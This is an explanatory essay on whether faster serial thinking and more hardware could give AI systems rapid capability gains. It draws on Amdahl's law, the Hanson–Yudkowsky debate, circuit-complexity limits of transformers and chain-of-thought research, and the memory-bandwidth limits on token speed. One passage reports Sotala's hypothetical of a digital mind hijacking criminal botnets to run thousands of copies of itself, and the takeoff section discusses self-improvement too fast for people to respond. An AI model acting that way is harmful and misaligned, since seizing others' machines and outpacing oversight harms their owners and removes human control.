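# Would faster serial thinking and added hardware give AI systems rapid capability gains?

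## The two routes and the claim made for them

People have long cited two differences between computers and brains as reasons to expect artificial intelligence (AI) to advance very quickly once it reaches a certain level. A computer can carry out a series of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, millions of times faster than nerve cells can. A program can also move onto more or larger machines, while a person's brain can't grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, included both in a 2002 list of the advantages of machine minds, and other writers have since used them too. Almost everyone accepts both differences, but people disagree about how much capability the speed or the hardware would add.

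### Serial and parallel computation

To make a loaf of bread, a baker mixes the dough, lets it rise, shapes it and bakes it, in that order. A second baker at the same table hardly shortens the wait. A hundred bakers with a hundred ovens can make a hundred loaves in the three hours it takes to make one, but the bakery needs quicker yeast or a hotter oven to finish any loaf sooner.

Computation works the same way. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Serial speed is the number of these steps a system completes per second. Throughput is the system's total output per second across everything it runs at once. The bakery with a hundred ovens has a hundred times the throughput of the single baker but the same serial speed.

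Most of today's leading AI systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model consists largely of numbers called weights, and developers train it by adjusting these weights over a huge body of text and practice problems until the output is good. A developer trains a model once. After that, anyone who has the weights can run it, and thousands of copies can run at the same time from the same weights. A running model produces text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A language model's serial speed is therefore roughly the number of tokens per second in one stream of text, while its throughput is the total tokens per second across all the streams on the machine.

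Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce the model. Test-time compute is the computation the finished model uses on a particular problem, by thinking longer or making more attempts. Extra hardware can increase either, or run more copies of the model. Engineers can also get more from existing hardware through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less computation for the same capability.

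### The 2002 list

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a theory of how minds work and listed what a mind on a computer could do that a human mind cannot, including "massive serialism". Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, which limits the speed of even the simplest human thought, while computer chips execute billions of steps a second, one after another. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine might carry out simple, routine deliberation orders of magnitude faster than harder kinds of thought, and that with enough hardware or good enough design, its whole intelligence might run faster than human deliberation.

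A chip running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. But a clock cycle and a nerve impulse do different amounts of work. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and they all operate at once. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses a crude figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain. By that figure, a single processor core doing two billion operations a second would need almost two months to match one second of the brain's work. So the ten-million-fold ratio applies to thoughts that take few operations, but it disappears for thoughts that take many unless the machine is also highly parallel. The 2002 paper already includes the reservation that an AI might have to "burn" its serial speed to imitate parallelism.

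The other entry is "the ability to add and absorb new hardware". A human brain has an upper limit typical of the species and loses neurons with age. An AI project with an impressive result might attract the money to buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power. Yudkowsky compared this with human evolution. Over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, brain size tripled relative to body size, and the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew to twice the size expected for a primate with a brain that large. Together, these changes make a sixfold increase. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the version of Moore's law used here, the same increase takes about 2.6 doublings, or 3.9 years.

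That comparison shows that engineers can multiply hardware far faster than evolution multiplied brain tissue. But both are inputs, so it does not show how much a program gains from running on six times the hardware. Human evolution cannot settle this either, because the brain's organisation changed as it grew. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more a matter of software than of hardware, but still found the figure impressive.

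He also listed the advantages humans had in 2002: far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the day, neural hardware with built-in support for recognising patterns, and a long record as "proven software". He warned that the strengths of ordinary computer programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI".

Ten years later, Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, treated the serial and parallel advantages separately. ("Uploads" are hypothetical human minds transferred into software.) A mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each of ours. Even a 10% advantage would add more than a month of thinking over a year. Sotala expected extra parallel power to act more like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once and more considerations entering each decision, though it would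 not necessarily make a mind faster. He pointed out that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This correlation is suggestive, but it comes entirely from brains, and a program may use added hardware quite differently.

Sotala also counted copying as an advantage. A human worker needs two decades or more of upbringing, at a cost of over $200,000 in the United States, whereas a digital mind can multiply as fast as hardware becomes available. In one illustrative estimate from the paper, a digital mind hijacks as many computers as the most successful criminal networks did, each a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 personal computer. If the mind needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, it can run 12,000 copies of itself. That number depends almost entirely on the assumed computing requirement. For uploads, Sotala cited a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second,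 and even at the bottom of that range the hijacked computers could not run one copy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom repeated both arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He stressed that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel, so a brain that relies on parallelism is poorly suited to them. The same difficulty limits how much a computer can gain from more processors.

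### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about that limit that engineers now know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job runs n times faster, and the rest runs as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

A job that takes an hour on one processor might consist of 54 minutes of work that many processors can share, so f = 0.9, and six minutes of steps that each depend on the one before. With a hundred processors, the 54 minutes shrink to about half a minute and the six minutes stay the same, so the job takes about six and a half minutes, a speedup of 9.2. A million processors would raise the speedup to just under 10, and no number of processors could take it past 10, because the six minutes remain.

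The formula applies whatever the source of the speedup. If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and waiting for deliveries takes up the other 10%, a mind that thinks a hundred times faster finishes the project 9.2 times as fast.

Twenty years later, Amdahl's law looked like a strong case against building computers with very many processors. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. By Amdahl's formula, a job with a serial share of just 1% should run 91 times faster on such a machine than on one processor, and a job with a serial share of 4% only 24 times faster. The Sandia group had achieved a speedup of 1,016 times on a simulation of unstable fluid flow. Gustafson explained that, outside academic exercises, users give a bigger computer a bigger problem, so the parallel part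 of the work grows with the machine while the serial part hardly changes.

If the one-hour job keeps its six serial minutes but the hundred processors fill the other 54 minutes with new work, they do in that hour what would take one processor 5,406 minutes, a speedup of 90. Amdahl's formula also gives 90, because six minutes out of 5,406 is a serial share of about 0.1%. A later note, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, traces the apparent conflict between the two laws to whether the serial share is measured on the parallel machine or on a single processor. In its example, ten processors spend 60% of a run on serial work. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6, while putting 60% straight into Amdahl's gives 1.6. But Amdahl's formula uses the share on a single processor, where the same serial work would be 13% of the run, and with that share it also gives 4.6.

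The value of added hardware for AI depends on the task. When a problem is fixed and most of its steps must be done one after another, more processors barely help, and only faster serial processing will produce the answer much sooner. But if solving a larger version of the problem is more useful, because the system can take in more data or examine more possibilities, the benefit can grow almost in proportion to the hardware.

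### More minds, faster minds or larger minds

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what cheap machine workers would do to a textbook economy. In the model, output grows each year by

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Here a is the improvement in general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, so their price halves every two years). The Greek letters measure how much output depends on human labour (α = 0.25), on ordinary capital such as factories (β = 0.5) and on computers (γ = 0.02). With these values the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. If machines can do any job a person can, human labour drops out of the formula and its weight passes to computers, so γ becomes 0.27. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every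 18 months.

The growth in this model comes from machine workers whose numbers can grow as fast as demand for them, on hardware that keeps getting cheaper. It doesn't require any machine to be smarter or faster than a person.

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about such models on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economy was full of sealed boxes, each much like a human but cheaper, and that nobody ever opened one to enlarge it, speed it up or redesign it. He denied that these changes are interchangeable. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years, although the researcher-years are equal, and that four chimpanzees do not add up to one person, although a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's. In a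 comment under one of Hanson's posts, he said that returns climb much more steeply for a larger or redesigned brain than for a faster mind, and he ranked more minds last.

Hanson replied that the quantity called "labour" in his model already combines the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training. He saw larger hardware and better software as mind parts like any others, which firms would buy and sell. The dispute was over how easily those parts improve and how much the improvement is worth.

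Some of Yudkowsky's examples support the ranking better than others. Human and chimpanzee brains differ in both size and design, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued instead that the main human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture, which needs no great advance in the brain's architecture.

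The claim about researchers has more support. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that science had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admitted that this was a distant impression of fields outside his own. If the cause is that discoveries have to build on earlier discoveries, more copies of an AI researcher would disappoint just as more humans have, but faster copies would not. If the cause is human institutions, or the slowness of sharing thoughts through speech, AI copies might work together much better than people do. Yudkowsky leaned towards the institutional explanation, which makes the case against relying on numbers alone weaker for AIs than for people.

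He also cited a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov took four months and 62 moves to beat a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand participants. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone. The match illustrates how adding people can help without being enough to win, but the example is flawed because Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in an added note.

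By 2013 Yudkowsky had also grown doubtful about the importance of hardware speed. As a teenager he used to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers were doing the research. By 2013 the serial speed of chips had, he noted, barely risen since 2004, and he thought it was not very likely that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an AI's self-improvement. He expected better algorithms to matter most, and thought an AI would be more likely to spread onto existing machines than to wait for new chips. He still expected very fast thinking at some stage, because processors are already so fast.

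Hanson accepted that hardware matters. In the 2011 post, he predicted that superintelligent machines will exist and will owe most of their ability to accumulated knowledge and computing resources. But he argued that the advantages of silicon are available to every competing team, so they don't let any one team leave the rest of the world behind. His argument is about who gets ahead, so one can agree with it and still expect AI as a whole to improve very fast.

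Hanson assumed that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded brains, but machine learning has since moved much faster than brain uploading, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes. The researcher Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing for gradual change. The part of Hanson's model about copying still holds, since a trained language model is as easy to copy as an upload would be.

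### What "rapid gain" can mean

People who expect rapid gains from speed or hardware may mean that the same results will arrive sooner, that an AI will reach results that were out of reach before, or that each gain will help produce the next. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that an AI would get the same results sooner. In Sotala's example, a mind with a 10% speed advantage does in eleven months what its rival does in twelve, but the work is no better. Amdahl's law limits the gain when part of the job cannot be sped up. A modest lead may still decide the outcome of a race or an emergency.

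A result is out of reach for a slower or smaller system if that system would not get there even with much more time. Four chimpanzees given a century would not produce a physics paper. In practice, the boundary is blurred. A proof that takes five hundred years of thought is out of reach for any one person, but a mind of the same quality running a thousand times faster could finish it in six months. Speed can therefore make a result achievable when time was the obstacle, but only if the mind could solve the problem in principle.

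Most predictions of a hard takeoff rely on gains that lead to further gains. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too fast for people to respond to, usually within hours to months. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the crucial number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Suppose each improvement in an AI leads to a further improvement k times as large. If k is 0.5, the total gain levels off at twice the first gain, and if k is 0.9, it levels off at ten times the first gain. If k is above 1, the gains keep growing until something reduces k.

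How long each round takes matters as much as k. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that come out late. Without that delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Rounds are short for an AI that can improve by rewriting its code or by taking over a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power it could use at once. They are longer in the "speed explosion", where AI researchers design the faster computers they themselves will run on, because every round includes building new chips.

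The high serial speed of computers does not determine how long a takeoff would last, though Yudkowsky argued from it in 2008 that a takeoff would probably need either less than a week or more than a century. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10¹⁵ consecutive operations in a week and somewhat under 10¹⁹ in a century. He reasoned in Hanson and Yudkowsky that this is a narrow band among all the possible numbers, so the number of operations a takeoff needs would probably fall outside it, and that any slow AI would lose to a quicker one. He called this version of the argument "pretty naive", and it is, because it assumes that nobody knows anything about how many operations a takeoff needs and that the AI never has to wait for anything else.

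Economists similarly distinguish fast growth from accelerating growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the models and found that automating all production would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research as well, so that machines improve machines, would make growth accelerate. In the main version of Hanson's model, technology improves at a fixed pace and growth settles at 45% a year. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, shifting about one percentage point of labour's weight from people to machines is enough to make growth accelerate without limit. Hanson kept to the fixed pace so that nobody could attribute the dramatic results to a peculiar feature of the model.

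## Why some problems need steps in sequence

Serial speed matters only if valuable work contains long chains of steps, each depending on the one before. Yudkowsky thought that human progress largely has this form. In the 2013 paper, he wrote that the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is mostly time, meaning the opportunity for events to happen one after another, a resource he called "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and someone had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor.

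Yudkowsky's modern example was the chipmaker Intel. Intel could have doubled its research staff, with some strain, to try to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, but it had not. He inferred that Intel expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that had to build on its current ones. That is reasonable, though other explanations also fit. Extra researchers may mostly duplicate their colleagues' discoveries. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

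### Serial depth in brains and processors

Neuroscientists have a "hundred-step rule", which Yudkowsky took from a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, takes at most about a hundred steps in a row. The visual cortex has billions of neurons, so the same act may take billions of steps in total, but nearly all of them must happen in parallel.

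A processor can run far more steps in sequence than a brain can in the same time. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 chip could run about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. A neuron firing 100 times a second would take about 32,000 years to fire that many times. A single conversation that ran nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² remarks. Yudkowsky acknowledged that each step on the chip is very simple, often no more than one multiplication.

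The historical argument is weaker than these figures make it look, because history shows the order in which discoveries came but not how much consecutive thinking that order required. Yudkowsky guessed that the thoughts separating his 2013 views from his 1997 views would fit into about twenty days of continuous thinking, although sixteen years had passed. If other people's progress is similar, most of the time between discoveries is not spent on necessary steps of thought, and a faster thinker would save only part of that time.

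By 2013, Yudkowsky also no longer expected ever faster chips to drive an AI's growth. New chip factories take so long to build that he thought an AI would invest in them only after using up quicker improvements. He instead expected thinking to speed up through a reduction in serial depth, the number of consecutive steps in a thought, with the speed of each step unchanged. The first AIs that people design would probably use far more consecutive steps than they need, and better algorithms or more parallel hardware could reduce the number.

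### Which chains have shortcuts

How much a chain of steps can be shortened depends on the problem. One person adding eight numbers needs seven additions in a row. Four people can add four pairs at once, then two of them add the four results, and one adds the last two, so the job takes three rounds. Each round halves the list, so with enough helpers, n numbers take about log₂ n rounds, or 20 rounds for a million numbers.

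Now take a rule that turns one number into another, and apply it to its own output again and again:

f(f(f(… f(x) …))).

Some rules have easy shortcuts. Adding 3 a million times is the same as adding 3 million once. If the rule shuffles five cards, the helpers can replace two shuffles with a single shuffle that has the same effect, so they can combine a million shuffles in pairs in 20 rounds, just as they added numbers. But they would need a table with more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe to combine two steps of a rule for hundred-digit numbers this way. Nobody knows a general shortcut for rules like that, so anyone who wants the result of the millionth step has to go through the steps before it.

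Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, express the difference with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NC contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in a number of rounds no greater than a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors no greater than a fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, (log₂ n)² is about 400, while a method that handles the items one by one takes a million steps.

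Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by doing their jobs in turn. Nobody has shown whether the reverse holds. Theorists have proved that certain problems, known as P-complete, are the hardest in P to parallelise. Any problem in P can be translated into any P-complete problem by a fast parallel method, so a fast parallel method for solving one P-complete problem would give one for everything in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its diagram and the values of its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, each after the gates that feed it.

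A claim that such a problem needs many steps in sequence therefore rests on the assumption that NC and P are different. Most theorists believe this, but it appears to have been still unproved in early December 2026. It is hard to prove that a problem needs large circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that all earlier bounds for one basic kind of problem grew only in proportion to the input, and that an OpenAI model proved a slightly higher one that November, for checking whether all the items in a list are different. The assumption may be proved soon. In the same month, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reacted to a run of AI proofs by predicting that an answer to the more famous question of P versus NP "is not far".

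### Why one pass of a language model is shallow

Most of today's language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from the tokens before it, and a small network then processes that information. All positions go through a layer at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers. A longer question gives each layer more to do in parallel, but the information still passes through only 96 layers. That number is close to the hundred steps a brain can take in a second, although a layer does much more work than one round of neurons firing.

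William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit exact in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They proved that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, provided that the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ is a small part of NC. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using ordinary logic gates and gates that detect whether most of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal attributed the limit to the transformer's highly parallel design, which also makes it practical to train at a massive scale. They expected any other design that trains at such a scale to have similar limits.

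A model gets past this limit by writing a chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. During training, the 96-layer model can process 32,768 tokens of existing text in 96 steps, because all the tokens are already there. Writing that many tokens takes 3,145,728 steps by Liu and colleagues' count, because the model has to finish each token before starting the next.

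Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer writing T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Their construction numbers the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it. At each step, the model looks up the values of the next gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the gate's value and writes it as the next token. The next pass reads that value as input, so all its layers are available for further computation, however many gates it took to reach the value.

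A very short chain adds almost nothing. If each token can be 0 or 1 and the chain is log₂ n tokens long, where n is the input length, there are only n possible chains, and a shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. Longer chains add a lot. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that with about n tokens, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input item by item and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. If the number of tokens can be any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the chain, they can simulate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

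Li and colleagues showed, without any unproved assumption, that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed precision cannot tell in a single pass whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s, a task that is easy with a chain of thought. For transformers with somewhat higher precision, the advantage of the chain depends on conjectures about circuits. All these proofs concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal also used a slightly idealised transformer, and warned that running a large model for so many passes would probably be impractical.

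Li and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers. When asked to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, models without a chain of thought were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the intermediate results solved the task. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. A model with a single layer could do this if it wrote down each result. Shallow models coped fairly well without a chain of thought when they had to add many numbers and take the remainder at the end, a task that is easy to parallelise.

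The failure on rearrangements shows how few sequential steps one pass can perform, but the problem itself does not need very many. It is the card-shuffling problem again, which helpers working in pairs can solve in log₂ n rounds. Liu and colleagues count it as serial only in a weaker, logarithmic sense.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues claimed more broadly that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation will not be enough. They called this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside TC, a class that contains the same problems as NC. They proposed that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences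 of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

The case is strongest for cellular automata. Rule 110 starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. Predicting a cell many rows down is P-complete, so if NC and P differ, no parallel method can do it quickly for every starting row. For physics, Liu and colleagues rely on the fact that colliding billiard balls, suitably arranged, can carry out any computation. For decisions, they constructed a set of problems and proved, on the usual assumption, that even acting nearly optimally in them is inherently serial.

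Liu and colleagues make a looser argument about mathematics, saying only that mathematical question answering is likely to be inherently serial. The quantities in a school word problem depend on one another, much like a circuit with arithmetic in place of logic, and the general problem of evaluating such circuits is P-complete. But a typical school problem, despite having the same form, takes only a handful of steps.

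They also proved a limit on diffusion models, which generate images and sometimes text by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many passes. Although each pass needs the result of the one before, as in a chain of thought, the whole model remains in TC⁰ even with infinitely many passes if the network that does the cleaning is limited to TC⁰, as a transformer's single pass is. This is because the process settles quickly. After T passes, the remaining error is roughly proportional to d/T, where d measures how many independent ways the output can vary. For an output of fixed size, some fixed number of passes therefore gets close enough however long the question is, and a fixed number of TC⁰ passes is still in TC⁰.

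Experiments that Liu and colleagues collected fit this account. Image quality stopped improving at around 300 passes in one experiment, and a text model did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The theorem applies only to well-trained networks whose output doesn't grow with the problem, so it doesn't rule out serial computation in a diffusion model that writes longer texts for harder questions. Still, it shows that a system can take many steps in sequence and gain little serial depth, which depends on whether later steps use earlier results to compute something new.

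### From the worst case to the usual case

All these classes describe the worst case. A problem lies outside NC if no fast parallel method solves every instance, even if one solves nearly all the instances that arise in practice. The proof about billiard balls uses a table set up as a computer, so it has little bearing on an ordinary game. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and add that a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough. A planner, for instance, can look a fixed number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the position it reaches.

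No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and textbooks used to present a proof that a problem was NP-complete as a reason to give up on it. Lance Fortnow, who teaches the subject, observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that software now often solves practical instances or gets close to the best solution. The same could happen with problems that are serial in the worst case. But some problems are hard in nearly every instance, and neither luck nor approximate answers would help with those.

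*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell these cases apart. A task's ceiling is the highest accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on inputs drawn in a given way. If a task is serial only in its worst cases, its ceiling may be close to 100%, and a model could do almost all of it in one pass. At the other extreme, a shallow circuit can do no better than guess. One example, if a standard conjecture about circuits holds, is combining a long random series of rearrangements drawn from a certain set of 60. The paper proves that when a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

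Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts on these rearrangements. With a chain, they solved series of every length tested, up to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. He and colleagues then tried open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the American competition AIME. Erasing the chain lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain.

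These large losses show that the models depend on what they write, but they don't show that the mathematics is deeply serial. Nobody knows how well the best possible one-pass solver would do on these two sets of problems. These models may do much worse than that without a chain, because they had learned to answer after a long one. A finished chain also often states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the reasoning. The finding that shuffling the sentences did no harm fits this explanation, since a reader can find a stated answer in any order. That finding doesn't show that a model could have written the sentences in any order. Tests of how much results improve with longer reasoning, covered later, are more direct evidence of the value of serial steps.

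Long practical tasks may have more steps that depend on earlier ones than a single question does. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argued this for software agents, which are AI systems that use a computer to carry out tasks. An agent's screen shows only part of the computer's state, and a command can change files that are not in view. The agent may therefore have to work through everything that has happened so far, in order, to know the current state. Keiblinger built a test from short programs in which each instruction can cause later ones to be skipped, so the only way to tell whether an instruction runs is to follow the program up to that point. Transformers and other parallel designs did sharply worse as the programs got deeper. A small network of an older type, which reads one item at a time and updates its memory after each, kept working on much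 deeper programs.

A real agent can work around this difficulty by keeping notes, or by listing the files on the computer instead of working out from memory what must be there. Keiblinger grants that notes can hold part of the state, but points out that the agent still has to interpret a long record correctly when it makes a decision. The test programs cannot show how often that record needs deep serial processing, because Keiblinger designed them to be serial.

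Complexity theory applies even less directly to science. NC and P contain precisely defined problems, each with an input and a correct output, and finding a better theory of matter is not that kind of problem. Discoveries do depend on earlier discoveries, as Yudkowsky argued, but researchers can often reach the same discovery by several routes, and many people can explore them at once. No one has measured the length of the shortest chain of steps between one major advance and the next.

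### The same mind, run faster

A mind that ran a thousand times faster, with nothing else changed, would finish a three-year chain of thought in a little over a day. A thousand ordinary minds would still need three years, unless they found a way to shorten the chain. The fast mind could also do the separate work of a thousand people by taking their tasks in turn, if it had enough memory to keep track of them. In that sense serial speed is more versatile than added numbers, because parallel workers can't in general match the speed of a fast serial worker on sequential work.

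A fast mind has a smaller advantage if slower minds find a parallel method. A mind that is a thousand times faster can do a million additions in a row in the time an ordinary mind takes to do a thousand. But enough ordinary minds, adding pairs of numbers at the same time, can reach the same sum in 20 rounds. The fast mind's lead also shrinks when it has to wait for something, such as an experiment.

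How much more a faster mind can solve in the same time depends on how quickly the work grows with a problem's size, n. If the work grows in proportion to n, a thousandfold speedup lets it solve problems a thousand times larger. If the work grows as n², the problems can be about 32 times larger. If it grows as 2ⁿ, as it does when the only method is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, the speedup allows about ten more choices. Yudkowsky gave this steep growth as the main argument for expecting an "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement in an AI leads to a smaller one, though he did not expect a fizzle himself. Liu and colleagues limit their hypothesis to problems that are practical to solve, because on harder ones the amount of computation matters more than its order.

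Speeding up a mind also doesn't change its concepts. Yudkowsky pointed out that some people probably can't understand linear algebra, however long they try. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could follow simple rules to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would eventually contain correct linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it. Working a thousand times faster would fill the tape a thousand times sooner, but only if someone had already worked out the rules for simulating von Neumann.

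## How fast AI systems run now, and what limits their speed

In 2026, leading language models usually generate about 40 to 70 tokens a second for each user, and the fastest services are roughly ten times faster. A chip's clock ticks billions of times a second, so even the fastest services take more than a million ticks per token. The chip spends most of that time moving numbers to where it can use them.

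### Making one token

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small processors that work in parallel. A large model's weights don't fit in the memory on the GPU chip itself, so they sit in separate memory chips beside it. To produce a token, the GPU reads the weights of the first layer, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text, passes the result to the second layer, and continues through the last layer. It then has to read the weights again for the next token, which it can't start early because that token depends on this one.

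Multiplying by the weights takes much less time than reading them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a model with 7 billion two-byte weights on an older Nvidia GPU, the A100. Reading those 14 gigabytes for each token takes about 7 milliseconds, so a single stream cannot exceed about 145 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle more than ten thousand tokens a second, so they are idle nearly all the time.

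In general, for a single stream,

tokens per second ≤ B / S,

where B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read each second, and S is the number of bytes of weights it has to read for each token. Many recent models divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for any one token. For these models, S counts only the active weights. A model with 50 billion active weights of one byte each has an S of 50 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 8 terabytes a second can go through them 160 times a second, so it produces at most 160 tokens a second.

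The same formula explains why models on phones are slow. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a small model with 8 billion weights, each compressed to half a byte. A phone's memory delivers about 77 gigabytes a second, which limits the model to about 19 tokens a second, however fast the phone's AI processor is.

Actual speeds are often well below the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on four types of GPU. Single streams ran at 35% to 81% of the ceiling on the L4, which has the slowest memory of the four, but at only 19% to 31% on the H100, which has the fastest. Faster memory helps less and less, as Amdahl's law predicts, because it does not shorten fixed delays such as the time to start each operation.

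### Ways past the ceiling

An operator can spread the weights over several chips, so that each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results before the next calculation can begin, about four times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out what this costs. In the simplest version of the model, the time per token is

8L(√N − 1) microseconds + S / (N × B),

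where L is the number of layers and N the number of chips, and a message takes one microsecond to pass between neighbouring chips. The second part, the reading time, shrinks as the operator adds chips, while the first part grows.

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights. On H100s, which read about 3.3 terabytes a second, the formula gives these results:

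| Chips | Reading weights | Combining results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and it runs slower on 400 than on four. Erdil neglected several practical delays, but the answer is about the right size. The testing company Artificial Analysis found in 2024 that the fastest GPU service for this model delivered about 150 tokens a second.

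For large models, the formula implies that the top speed falls roughly with the square root of the model's size and rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A GPU with eight times the bandwidth would run a model about twice as fast. *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work by Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil did it, adds that without communication delays, an operator could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely. Shorter delays or fewer exchanges would help more than faster memory. Some models already run two parts of each layer side by side, which can halve the number of exchanges.

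*LIMINAL* (2025), a theoretical study of the same limits, gives a higher estimate of what good engineering could achieve. It puts the maximum for Llama 405B, a model almost six times larger, at about 750 tokens a second on the best GPU memory of the time. Erdil's square-root rule gives 56 tokens a second for a model of that size, close to what the leading GPU services had managed. Even in *LIMINAL*'s estimates, quadrupling the bandwidth only triples the speed. Going beyond 10,000 tokens a second would take smaller models, shorter texts or some way to produce more tokens in parallel.

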